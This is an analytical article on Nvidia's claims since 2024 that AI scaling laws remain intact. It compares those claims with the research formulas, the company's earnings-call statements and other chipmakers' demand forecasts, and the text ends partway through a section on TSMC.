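# Nvidia's claims that AI scaling continues, and its commercial stake in them

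## Scaling laws and how a chip supplier reports demand

Nvidia, an American company, sells most of the chips used to train and run AI models. In the three months to 25 October 2026 it took in $115.8 billion, about 93 percent of it from data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Since 2024 its executives have told investors that the "scaling laws" of AI still hold, which means roughly that developers who spend more on computing will keep getting better models. Jensen Huang made most of these statements as chief executive. He resigned on 12 November 2026, as Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reported, and Colette Kress, the longtime finance chief, now speaks for the company as interim chief executive.

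Nvidia sells AI chips, so it benefits when customers believe that more computing is worthwhile, and it is unclear how much weight its claims about scaling deserve. Judging this requires some knowledge of what researchers mean by a scaling law and what a chip supplier means when it reports demand.

### Loss and computing

A language model learns by predicting text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The average penalty is the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

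Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a wide range of models, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They found that the loss falls along a power law as computing rises:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

L is the loss and C is the computing used in training. C₀ is a constant fitted to the data, about 310 million petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The exponent, 0.050, sets how quickly the loss falls as C grows. The formula assumes that the developer has enough text and divides the computing sensibly between a bigger model and more training. Under those conditions, the relation held across eight orders of magnitude of computing.

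The exponent is small, so the loss falls slowly as computing increases. The formula gives a loss of 2.66 with one petaflop/s-day and 2.37 with ten, because 10 to the power of −0.050 is 0.89. That 11 percent reduction raises the probability that the model typically gives to the right token from about 7 percent to a little over 9 percent. Another tenfold increase, to 100 petaflop/s-days, lowers the loss by a further 11 percent, to 2.11. Halving the loss would take about a million times the computing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, similarly states that each doubling of model size or of data lowers the loss by only a few percent.

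Even this is too generous at the top end. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach a loss of zero, and Kaplan and colleagues expected their formula to break down somewhere around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and built a floor into the formula:

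L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Computing affects the loss through N and D, since training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations.

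The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding in the original paper made the fit worse. The corrected values are E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

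The tenfold example can be run again from Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their findings. It had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives a predicted loss of 1.97. Ten times the computing, split evenly between parameters and tokens, allows about 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens, and lowers the predicted loss to 1.92. The total loss falls by less than 3 percent, but the part above the floor, which is the only part that can be removed, falls by about a third, from 0.157 to 0.104. Which figure is the right measure of progress depends on where the floor, E, lies. Nobody knows that very exactly, since the standard error on E is 0.03, more than half of the gain in the example. The example also extrapolates well beyond the models used for the fit, which had at most about 16 billion parameters.

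A scaling law describes diminishing returns even when it holds. Someone who says the curve continues may therefore be describing the same curve as someone who says each further improvement takes far more compute than the last.

The curve also depends on how developers train their models. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any extra computing for larger models. With ten times the computing, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate. They attributed part of the disagreement to the earlier team's use of one training schedule for runs of every length, and part to the small size of its models. To test their conclusion, they trained Chinchilla with the same computing as an earlier model called Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times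 the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent.

### What the law leaves out

A scaling law forecasts loss. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to find out whether a lower loss makes a model better at tasks people care about. They suspected that a smooth loss curve might hide sudden improvements in ability. If so, a 3 percent fall in loss could matter a great deal.

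Chinchilla gives some idea of how closely loss and performance are linked. Its loss was lower than Gopher's on every part of a large and varied collection of text. On MMLU, it did better than Gopher in 51 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Its unprompted text was about as toxic as Gopher's. Lower loss went with better performance in most cases, but one could not have predicted the exam results from the loss.

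The link to revenue is even less direct, because a more useful model may not earn back what it cost, and neither formula has a term for prices, customers or chips. The laws count arithmetic operations, so a processor that performs more of them per dollar lets a developer reach the same loss for less money. Even if the laws hold, concluding that Nvidia will sell more requires several further assumptions about what buyers will pay for and from whom they will buy it.

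### Nvidia's three kinds of scaling

Nvidia uses the term "scaling laws" more broadly than the research papers do. In the company's February 2025 explainer, *How Scaling Laws Drive Smarter, More Powerful AI*, Briski described three laws, where the field had long had one.

The original scaling law concerns pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. In Briski's version, developers who increase data, model size and computing together can expect predictable improvements in "model intelligence and accuracy", which is a broader claim than a predictable reduction in loss.

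Post-training scaling covers techniques applied to a model after pretraining. These include further training on specialized data and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to produce more of the answers that earn a reward. As Briski states the law, such techniques can make a pretrained model more accurate, more efficient or better suited to a particular field.

In test-time scaling, which Nvidia also calls long thinking, a finished model uses extra computing to work through a problem before responding. It might generate many answers and choose the most common one. Running a finished model is called inference, and Nvidia's executives often call test-time scaling "inference" scaling on earnings calls.

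Briski links to a research paper that sets out the law only for pretraining. The explainer "posits" the post-training law without giving a formula, but it estimates that all the specialized versions of a popular model could together use around 30 times the computing that went into pretraining the original. That figure describes how much computing people might use and doesn't measure how much the models improve in return. Some of the techniques Briski lists, such as pruning and distillation, are even meant to produce smaller models that need less computing to run.

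The test-time law is in a similar position. Briski writes that a hard question can take over 100 times the computing of a single quick answer, and cites unnamed studies in which the extra computing produced better responses. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1 had just come out, so there were working examples of the technique. But a customer would need a fitted curve with an exponent to estimate the return on the next tenfold increase in computing. When Nvidia adopted the phrase "three scaling laws", its explainer offered a law of that kind only for pretraining.

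Briski opens by comparing scaling laws to the rule that what goes up must come down. The comparison makes the pretraining law sound more settled than it is, since the law had needed one substantial revision by 2022 and a correction to its constants in 2024.

### Nvidia's place in the supply chain

Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies to make them. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the processors, Micron, Samsung and SK hynix supply memory, and firms such as Amkor and SPIL package the parts together. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's data center revenue was $107.6 billion in the latest quarter. Hyperscalers, the few largest cloud companies, accounted for $60.1 billion of that, and the other $47.5 billion came from smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises.

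The companies that train the best-known models often get Nvidia's chips through cloud companies. In NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress said that Nvidia served OpenAI through its cloud partners Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. An order from a cloud company therefore reflects that company's guess about what its customers will want, and only indirectly those customers' own guesses about AI.

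### How the quarterly report works

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January and is named for the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026 ended on 25 January 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026), so most of what the company labels 2026 took place in 2025. For example, Nvidia held its "Q3 2026" call in November 2025. Fiscal 2027 (FY2027) runs to late January 2027.

Nvidia follows the same routine each quarter. For the quarter that ended in April 2026, it scheduled the release of results for about 1:20 p.m. Pacific time, with written commentary from the finance chief immediately afterwards and a conference call at 2:00 (NVIDIA, 2026). Executives begin the call with prepared remarks, then take questions only from financial analysts and institutional investors. Everyone else, including AI researchers, can listen. Kress called the three scaling laws "intact" in the prepared remarks of November 2025.

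The results report money already earned. Most of the other figures concern the future, and some are much firmer than others.

Guidance is Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter. In August 2026, NVIDIA (2026) forecast revenue of $108.0 billion, plus or minus 2 percent, for the quarter ending in October. Actual revenue was over $5 billion above the top of that range. Anyone can check guidance within three months, but it still needs careful reading. The forecast for the current quarter is $130 billion, 12 percent more than last quarter's revenue, but the quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4 percent.

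A signed purchase order commits a customer to buy at an agreed price, though how firmly depends on the cancellation terms in each contract. The order also commits Nvidia to that price. The company expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods, to fall from 74.8 percent to between 71 and 72 percent this quarter, and Tom's Hardware attributes this to Nvidia's honoring orders at old prices while its own costs rise. Orders that a supplier only expects are even less certain. Kress told investors in November 2025 that sizable orders from China for the H20 chip "never materialized" in that quarter, and blamed geopolitics and growing competition there.

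Nvidia uses "visibility" to mean revenue it expects based on orders and customers' forecasts. On the same call, Kress said the company had visibility to half a trillion dollars of revenue from its two newest chip families, Blackwell and Rubin. The prepared remarks did not separate signed orders from forecasts. According to Longport, a financial site, Kress said that the figure would grow and that it did not yet fully count some recent agreements.

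The period such a number covers is easy to misread. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) described it as $500 billion of spending over the next 14 months, but Kress had counted from the start of 2025 to the end of 2026, so Nvidia had already booked part of it as revenue. The company's total revenue from late January to late October 2025 was about $148 billion. Some of that came from older chips that the $500 billion excludes, but enough of it counted that the amount still to come was well below $500 billion.

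Supply commitments are purchases and manufacturing capacity that Nvidia has promised to pay its own suppliers for. They stood at $390 billion at the end of October 2026, according to the finance chief's written commentary. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026), a German report on the results, stresses that such commitments are contractual obligations spread over several years and that Nvidia has yet to pay most of them. If customers buy less than Nvidia expects, it may have to pay for parts it cannot sell, though how many depends on what each contract allows it to cancel or postpone.

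## What Nvidia said about scaling, and when

In the two weeks before Nvidia's earnings call of 20 November 2024, three news organizations reported that AI models were improving less than their developers had hoped. On 9 November The Information, a technology news site, wrote that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. On 11 November Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another lab, said the gains from scaling up pretraining had leveled off. On 13 November Bloomberg reported that Google and Anthropic were having similar trouble with their newest models.

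Most of the people who described the disappointing models were anonymous, and none of the three outlets published a loss curve, so it was unclear what had gone wrong. The new models might have fallen short of the scaling law, or they might have followed it to a point where much more computing yields only a small improvement. Either explanation was bad news for a chip supplier, since it could persuade a customer that the next cluster of chips was not worth its price.

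### Huang's answer in November 2024

C.J. Muse, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, opened the questions on the call by asking Huang whether scaling had stalled and whether the issue was raising demand for Blackwell, which Nvidia was just starting to ship. According to Motley Fool's *Nvidia (NVDA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024), Huang replied that pretraining scaling "is intact, and it's continuing". He added that it was an empirical law, not a physical one, and that developers were learning that "it's not enough".

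Huang conceded more than the word "intact" suggests. Sutskever thought the gains from pretraining had leveled off, while Huang thought they continued but that developers also needed something else. Huang denied that the scaling law had stopped holding, but he was more careful than Briski was in Nvidia's explainer three months later. An empirical law may stop holding at some point, and nobody can rule that out from the formula.

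Huang also described post-training scaling and test-time scaling. In post-training, he said, developers had moved from reinforcement learning on human feedback to feedback from other AI systems and to synthetic data, which is training examples generated by a model. For test-time scaling, he pointed to OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released two months earlier, and said that the longer it thinks, the better its answers. Outsiders could partly check that claim, because o1 was on sale and OpenAI had published a chart showing its score on a mathematics exam rising with the computing it used.

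Huang gave weaker support for the claim about pretraining, which was the one in dispute. He said the evidence showed that pretraining continued to scale, but his only figures were cluster sizes. The last generation of models had ended up on about 100,000 Hopper chips, and the next would start on 100,000 of the faster Blackwells. Those figures describe how much computing developers planned to use, and a developer could use all of it and still get a disappointing model.

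He then said that there were now three ways of scaling and that, as a result, demand for Nvidia's products was "really great". A little later he said that inference was "really starting to scale up for our company", meaning that Nvidia was selling more chips for it. Within one answer, he had used scaling to mean first a relation between computing and model quality, and then growth in Nvidia's sales. Executives made the same shift in meaning in later remarks, and it is easy to miss when listening.

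### From three ways to three laws

Less than seven weeks later, Huang was calling the "ways" laws. In his keynote on 6 January 2025 at CES, a trade show in Las Vegas, he said that the original scaling law continued and that two more had emerged. He compared post-training to a coach giving a student feedback after school. He again ended with demand, saying that all this was driving enormous interest in Blackwell. The keynote gave no fitted curve for the two newer laws, and neither did Briski's explainer a month later, so the change from "ways" to "laws" was mainly one of name.

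On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that did about as well as o1 on many mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for V3, the model it built R1 on, cost under $6 million. That figure excluded earlier experiments and salaries, but it was still far below what investors thought such a model cost. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, and the company lost about $590 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any American company.

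DeepSeek's result suggested that a lab could get a good model with less computing. This differed from the plateau suggested by the November articles, in which labs were getting too little improvement from additional computing. In the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, a more efficient training method lowers the constant C₀ and does not change the exponent. If a method makes training ten times as efficient, a developer can reach the same loss with a tenth of the computing, or use the same amount and get a loss 11 percent lower. The law holds in both cases, but Nvidia's sales depend on which option customers choose.

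Nvidia responded the same day. In a press statement, it called R1 an excellent advance and a perfect example of test-time scaling, repeated that there were three scaling laws, and pointed out that inference requires large numbers of Nvidia's chips. The test-time scaling description was fair, since R1 writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. But investors were worried about the cost of training, and Nvidia responded by discussing the cost of running the finished model. It did not estimate how far spending on inference might offset any drop in spending on training.

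A month later, on the call of 26 February, Kress said in her prepared remarks that a reasoning model could need 100 times as much computing per task as a model that answers at once. Briski's explainer gave a similar figure that month. In the release that accompanied the results, Huang said reasoning had added another scaling law. By then Nvidia was citing the product that had set off the share fall as a reason to buy more chips. The argument could well be right, but like Briski's, it leaves out how much the extra computing improves the answers.

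Huang made the boldest version of the claim on 18 March 2025 at GTC, Nvidia's conference. He said almost the entire world had been wrong about scaling. The industry, he said, needed easily a hundred times more computing than "we thought we needed this time last year", because of reasoning and agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks).

He gave two ways to reach a hundred. A reasoning model might produce a hundred times as many tokens as one that answers directly. Alternatively, a more complex model might produce ten times as many tokens and have to produce them ten times faster so that the user does not lose patience, for a combined factor of a hundred.

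The arithmetic of the second route is doubtful. Suppose a model used to produce 500 tokens in ten seconds and now produces 5,000 in the same time. The tenfold increase in work and the tenfold increase in speed are the same factor of ten, counted twice. To reach a factor of a hundred, each token would also have to require about ten times as much computing capacity. This could be partly true, because a more complex model may do more arithmetic per token and chips are less efficient when they serve each user very quickly. Huang did not show that these effects together account for a factor of ten.

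Huang's hundredfold claim also lacks a public baseline. He compared the new requirement with what "we" had expected a year before, but Nvidia had not published that expectation as a number, so nobody outside the company can work out whether the true multiple was 20 or 200. The claim is therefore hard to score as a forecast, though its direction was clear enough.

### "Remain intact"

In her prepared remarks on the 19 November 2025 call, Kress said that the three scaling laws "remain intact". She did not repeat Huang's qualifications from the year before, that the laws were empirical and that pretraining was not enough. She also applied "intact" to all three laws, whereas Huang had applied it only to pretraining.

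Kress then described what she called a virtuous cycle, in which the scaling laws and access to computing produce better AI, and better AI brings more adoption and more profit. The figures NVIDIA gave next were all commercial. OpenAI had 800 million weekly users and a million business customers, and Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen from $1 billion at the start of the year to $7 billion. Such growth is rather indirect evidence for a scaling law, because one would expect it not only if models were getting better but also if many people were discovering models that were already good enough.

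Huang brought up the subject twice more that day, both times in answers to questions about something else. Muse had asked whether chip supply could catch up with demand in the next 12 to 18 months. During a long reply, Huang said he had just been reading a text message from "Demis", evidently Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to Huang, Hassabis said that pretraining and post-training were "fully intact". Huang also said that Gemini 3, which Google had launched the day before, had made a huge jump in quality by taking advantage of the scaling laws.

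This was better evidence than anything else Nvidia offered on the call. Hassabis's lab had just trained a leading model and could compare it with the previous one. Google had trained Gemini 3 on its own chips, so Hassabis had no obvious reason to help Nvidia sell more products. His message also matched what Google's researchers were saying publicly. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, had written on launch day that the improvement came from better pretraining and post-training, and that he saw no walls ahead.

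Still, investors heard Hassabis's private message secondhand from Huang, who wanted them to believe it, and it concerned a product that its maker was promoting. Vinyals's phrase about better pretraining could include new methods, and gains from those would not count as scaling. Hassabis's message, as Huang relayed it, did not cover test-time scaling.

On the other occasion, Jim Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked what share of Nvidia's shipments might be for inference in a year. Nvidia had previously said the share was roughly 40 percent. Huang replied that three scaling laws were operating at once and that the computing they required had "gone completely exponential". He said it was hard to know what the percentage would be, but he hoped that inference would become very large.

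Exponential growth in computing is good news for a chip supplier but more ambiguous for the buyer. Scaling laws have diminishing returns, so even steady progress in AI would require exponential growth in computing. The word "exponential" sounds like good news about AI, but a listener can infer little from it about whether the progress is worth the money.

Scaling was only a small part of Nvidia's argument that day. Huang began by saying that there had been a lot of talk about an AI bubble but that Nvidia saw "something very different". He based his case on three shifts: companies were moving ordinary software from general-purpose processors to Nvidia's graphics chips, replacing older machine learning with generative AI in search and advertising, and starting to use agents. The first shift would continue even if AI models stopped improving. The second mostly requires that current models beat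 the older methods, and Huang cited Meta, which had reported a rise of over 5 percent in ad conversions on Instagram from a new recommendation model.

The written release for the same quarter was vaguer. Huang said in it that demand for computing was compounding "across training and inference" and that the AI ecosystem was "scaling fast" (NVIDIA, 2025). He explained the latter as more model makers, startups, industries and countries, so "scaling" here meant growth in the number of customers.

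### From scaling to revenue

In 2026 Nvidia added a fourth law, "agentic" scaling, to its list. The idea is that people can get more done by running more agents for longer, with each agent planning, using software tools and checking its work. Like test-time scaling, agentic scaling uses more computing on a finished model, but for a whole task rather than a single answer, and perhaps across many agents at once.

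But the company's main message was changing. Executives increasingly said that compute is revenue, meaning that a customer who installs more chips will earn more money. Nobody mentioned scaling laws in NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 26 August 2026. Kress said instead that "more compute drives more revenue", and supported this by pointing out that the large cloud companies' revenue was growing faster and their margins were widening as new chips came online.

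Kress said of the leading AI labs that more computing meant more intelligence, more users and more revenue. The link from computing to intelligence was effectively the older scaling claim, but she used it here as the first step in an argument about income and offered no separate evidence for it.

Huang made the same argument in his answers. Joe Moore of Morgan Stanley asked why Nvidia was confident enough to forecast 70 percent growth for a whole fiscal year, which it had not done before. Huang said that AI had become useful and that an agent needs perhaps 15 to 100 times as much computing as a person using the model directly. When Muse asked about agents and inference, Huang divided building and running a model into four phases: preparing data, pretraining, post-training and agentic inference. A year earlier he had presented the last three as laws by which AI improves. Now he presented them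 as jobs the same Nvidia machine could do, which made it a safer purchase.

Ben Reitzes of Melius Research asked the question that came closest to scaling. He said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself, was apparently going very well at Anthropic and OpenAI, and that OpenAI had said it could reach artificial general intelligence by the end of the year. He asked what that would do to demand. Huang said that demand would "inflect further". He expected Nvidia, which had about 40,000 employees, to one day have 400,000 or even 4 million agents running continuously, but he gave no date.

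Huang said of self-improvement that "we're kind of recursive at this point". His example was an agent that reflects on a finished task and updates a file of written instructions so that it does better next time. He called this coarse-grained, and it is much weaker than what Reitzes was asking about. Updating the instructions may make the agent more useful, but it doesn't change the underlying model. AI developers usually use "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI that helps build a more capable successor.

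He was equally relaxed about AGI. For many tasks, he said, one could argue that it had already arrived, and he called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point". What mattered to the industry was that AI did useful work, that it generated "profitable tokens", and that more computing would generate more of them. (Customers of AI services often pay by the token, so a token is profitable if it sells for more than it costs to produce.)

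This differs from the claim Huang defended in November 2024, and in some ways it is a better one to put to investors. They can look up the cloud companies' revenue and margins every quarter, while only a few labs know the loss of their latest models. But Huang also gave evidence that investors could not look up. He said he had heard "the other day" that data centers costing $50 billion were earning back the investment in less than a year, and he did not say from whom.

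The new claim also rests on fewer assumptions. If customers are waiting for capacity, a cloud company that adds chips will earn more, even if next year's models are no better than this year's. So the change of message doesn't show that Nvidia's executives had stopped believing in scaling. They may have found a simpler argument now that their customers were making money. But the August call is less useful than the November 2025 call for judging whether scaling continued through 2026.

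Kress led the next call, on 17 November, as interim chief executive after Huang's resignation. According to Mint's *Who will replace Jensen Huang?*, the board reinstated Huang as chief executive on 23 November.

NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* includes long passages from Kress's opening remarks, in which she talked about revenue, supply agreements that run to the end of the decade, export controls and "sustainable demand". She did not mention scaling laws in those passages, though they may have come up elsewhere on the call. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, judged that Nvidia had shown it could carry on without its founder but had not shown who would decide its direction. With that on investors' minds, it would have been surprising for Nvidia to spend time on pretraining.

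Kress did get a question about a slowdown two weeks later, when Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS asked about the worry that AI spending might peak in 2027 or 2028, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Says AI Demand Still Outstrips Supply Despite Export Controls*. She said she had seen no data to support it, and cited over $2.5 trillion in cloud agreements that the large cloud companies and others still had to carry out. At another point she said, "Everything is completely still intact". The word "intact" had earlier been applied to the scaling laws, but here she was talking about Nvidia's growth plans and future products.

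### Did the claims follow the doubts?

A skeptic might suspect that Nvidia's executives bring up scaling laws after bad news and drop the subject once investors stop worrying. The table covers seven of the eleven earnings calls Nvidia held from May 2024 to November 2026.

| Call | Doubt in the news beforehand | Who raised scaling | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2024 | No prominent plateau report | Huang, who said that training continued to scale | Prepared remarks |
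| 28 August 2024 | Doubts about the return on AI spending | Huang, who said that developers still saw benefits from scaling | Discussion with analysts |
| 20 November 2024 | Plateau reports 7 to 11 days earlier | Muse, then Huang | Answer to a direct question |
| 26 February 2025 | DeepSeek share fall 30 days earlier | Kress and Huang | Prepared remarks and answers |
| 19 November 2025 | Talk of an AI bubble; disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 in August | Kress, then Huang twice | Prepared remarks, and answers to questions on other subjects |
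| 26 August 2026 | No prominent plateau report | Nobody | None |
| 17 November 2026 | Fears that AI spending would slow | Not Kress, in the opening remarks quoted by the press | Unclear |

The table leaves out the calls of May and August 2025 and of February and May 2026, so it cannot show how often executives brought up scaling in calm and nervous quarters. The missing August 2025 call matters in particular because it came only weeks after the disappointment with GPT-5.

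Nvidia made its strongest statements about scaling in November 2024, February 2025 and November 2025, when investors were worried. It did not bring up the subject in August 2026, when an analyst was asking how much self-improving AI would add to demand. At first sight, this pattern fits fairly well with the suspicion that Nvidia's commercial interests shaped its claims, but there are several reasons not to make too much of it.

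Nvidia sets the dates of its earnings calls long in advance. At the end of the November 2025 call, Toshiya Hari, the head of investor relations, announced that the next would be on 25 February. At the end of the August 2026 call, he announced the next for 17 November, before anyone could know that Huang would resign five days before it. Because the calls are about 13 weeks apart, every report of a plateau is followed by one within about 13 weeks, and on average within six or seven. Huang defended scaling eleven days after The Information's article, but this does not show that he chose the moment.

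He didn't choose the subject either. Muse raised it, and declining to answer would have alarmed people more than almost any answer. Analysts ask about whatever worries their clients, so the format itself creates some link between bad news and reassurance. The group of analysts is also small, and the same eight asked all the questions in November 2025 and August 2026.

Huang had also been saying similar things before the first plateau report appeared, including on the May and August 2024 calls. A closer example is in the Reuters article itself, which quoted him telling a conference in India the month before that the industry had discovered a second scaling law, at inference, and that this was one reason for the very high demand for Blackwell. So he did not invent the argument to answer Sutskever. The reports may have changed his emphasis, since on 20 November he had to defend pretraining explicitly.

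Nvidia's statements about scaling on the November 2025 call are harder to explain away, because none of the eight analysts asked whether scaling laws still held. Kress said in her prepared remarks that they did, and Huang brought up the subject in two answers where he could easily have left it out. The company evidently wanted investors to hear this at a time when they were hearing a lot about a bubble.

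Even on the November 2025 call, Nvidia's executives may have talked about scaling because there was news to report. Gemini 3 had come out the day before, and Google's researchers were crediting pretraining. Similarly, o1 came out two months before the November 2024 call, and R1 five weeks before the one in February 2025. Each time, the executives had both a worry to calm and a new model to point to. An honest observer would also have talked about scaling more in those weeks, so we can't tell from the timing whether the executives were reassuring investors or reporting the news.

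Only the August 2026 call in the table helps to separate these explanations. If executives brought up scaling mainly because there was progress to report, they should have said a lot about it on that call, given what Reitzes had just said about Anthropic and OpenAI. Huang had a direct invitation to say that more computing was producing better models, but he talked about profitable tokens. This suggests that executives had used the scaling laws to answer doubts about the value of computing, and that Huang had less use for them once customers' revenue reduced those doubts. But this is a single call, and he may just have grown tired of the phrase.

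The doubts of late 2026 were different. Nvidia's shares had fallen amid what Hindustan Times' *'We've got this'* described as broader fears that AI spending was about to slow. Kress answered Arcuri by citing contracts. A scaling law would not have done much to address those fears, because customers can run out of money or electricity even if the law holds.

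## What other chip suppliers said

Other chip suppliers, including some that compete with Nvidia and some that sell to it, also told investors in 2025 and 2026 that demand for AI computing would keep growing. Their executives mostly talked about orders and manufacturing capacity, and said much less about whether more computing still makes models better, so their agreement offers only limited support for what Huang and Kress were saying about scaling.

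These companies sell different things, and different kinds of growth in AI would help them most. (An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic that AI models need. Nvidia's graphics processors are the best-known kind.)

| Company | What it sells for AI | Growth that helps it most |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Accelerators, and general-purpose server processors (CPUs) | More use of finished models, especially by agents |
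| Broadcom | Custom accelerators and networking chips | Growth at the few developers large enough to want their own chip |
| Micron | Memory | Any growth, but especially models that reason at length |
| TSMC | Manufacturing of nearly all leading AI chips | Any growth |
| ASML | Machines for making chips | Chipmakers' confidence about demand several years ahead |

### Forecasts and products

On 3 November 2026 Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, forecast that the company's revenue would grow by more than 80 percent in 2027. She expected server revenue to double and data center AI revenue to grow faster than she had projected 90 days earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD Stock Surges After Hours As Q3 Sales Surge 45%* (2026). She also said AMD had more demand than it could supply.

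Su connected this demand to agents. An agent that browses the web or tests code has to run ordinary programs, which run on CPUs. DonanımHaber's *AMD'nin veri merkezi gelirleri ikiye katlandı, hisseleri yükseldi* (2026), a Turkish report on the results, reports that she expected demand to rise considerably as agents spread and took on more complex tasks. This is a forecast about how people will use AI, and AMD, which sells CPUs, would benefit if it came true.

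Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, said in March 2026 that the company had "line of sight" to more than $100 billion of AI chip sales in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Broadcom CEO sees AI chip sales topping $128 billion in 2027* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars. "Line of sight" seems about as loose a term as Nvidia's "visibility". By 2 September he was forecasting about $115 billion for fiscal 2027 and $230 billion for fiscal 2028, Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Sees $230B In AI Revenue By 2028* (2026) reported. The 2028 figure would be about four times the roughly $58 billion that Broadcom expected for fiscal 2026. Tan said Broadcom had secured the supplies to meet both forecasts, but customers might still not take the chips.

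Much of the forecast depends on two AI labs. Anthropic plans to install another 5 gigawatts of Broadcom-designed chips in 2027 and 10 more in 2028 (the industry measures data centers by the power they draw). Tan also saw a path for OpenAI to install more than 5 gigawatts in 2028. He compared the two labs to geniuses in outer Mongolia who "need to go to college to fulfill their potential", with Broadcom's chips and infrastructure as the college. The comparison implies that the labs would do better work with more computing, which is fairly close to a claim about scaling, but Tan didn't say how much better. He also said Broadcom was helping to create sources of financing for the labs, so his forecast depends partly on whether they can raise the money.

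On the same call, Tan said that Broadcom could "ship significantly more" but wondered whether customers would deploy the chips on time (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). The remark was less convenient for Broadcom, though it also helped to excuse a revenue forecast for the next quarter that was below what Wall Street expected. Still, it means that a customer can take delivery of chips before it has a building or electricity for them, so a supplier's sales can rise before anyone does more computing.

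Memory makers gain from both training and inference, and particularly from long reasoning. A model stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed and reads them back to produce the next one, so a longer chain of reasoning takes up more memory. In December 2025 Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, forecast that the market for high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that sits beside an accelerator, would grow from about $35 billion in 2025 to about $100 billion in 2028. Micron had previously expected it to reach that size two years later.

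In October 2026 Samsung, another memory maker, forecast that its quarterly operating profit would rise more than 780 percent from a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). Memory was scarce by then and prices had risen, so we can't tell from the jump in profit how much more memory AI companies were using.

ASML, the furthest of the five from the AI labs, is a Dutch company that makes the machines TSMC and other manufacturers use to print circuits onto silicon. In October 2025 it said only that it did not expect its 2026 revenue to fall below 2025's, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. In January 2026 its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that many customers had become more confident that AI demand would last. onvista's *TSMC trotz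 Rekordgewinn mit verhaltenem Ausblick* (2026) reported that by October ASML described its order book for 2028 as well filled, and that some customers wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030. ASML's outlook improved because its customers changed their plans, and Fouquet was open about relying on their judgment.

The executives mostly emphasized the products their companies sell. It would be a mistake to read too much into this, since executives know their own markets best and analysts ask about them. TSMC (2026) also told investors in July that agents were bringing CPUs back into AI data centers, and it had less reason than AMD to promote one kind of chip over the other because it manufactures both CPUs and accelerators.

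But these forecasts, like Nvidia's claim that compute is revenue, could come true even if models don't improve, so they are weak evidence on the question Muse asked Huang in November 2024.

### TSMC's check with its customers' customers

TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, so it has little reason to care which of them wins or whether buyers use the chips for training or inference. But it could lose a great deal if demand fails, because it owns the factories, which cost money even when half empty. Developing a new manufacturing process and bringing it to full production takes more than five years.

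On 15 January 2026, TSMC said it would spend between $52 billion and $56 billion on factories and equipment that year, up from $40.9 billion in 2025. JPMorgan analyst Gokul Hariharan asked TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, what he was hearing about demand, given the fear of a bubble. Wei answered that he was "also very nervous about it" and that investing carelessly would be a big disaster for the company, according to TSMC's transcript, *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

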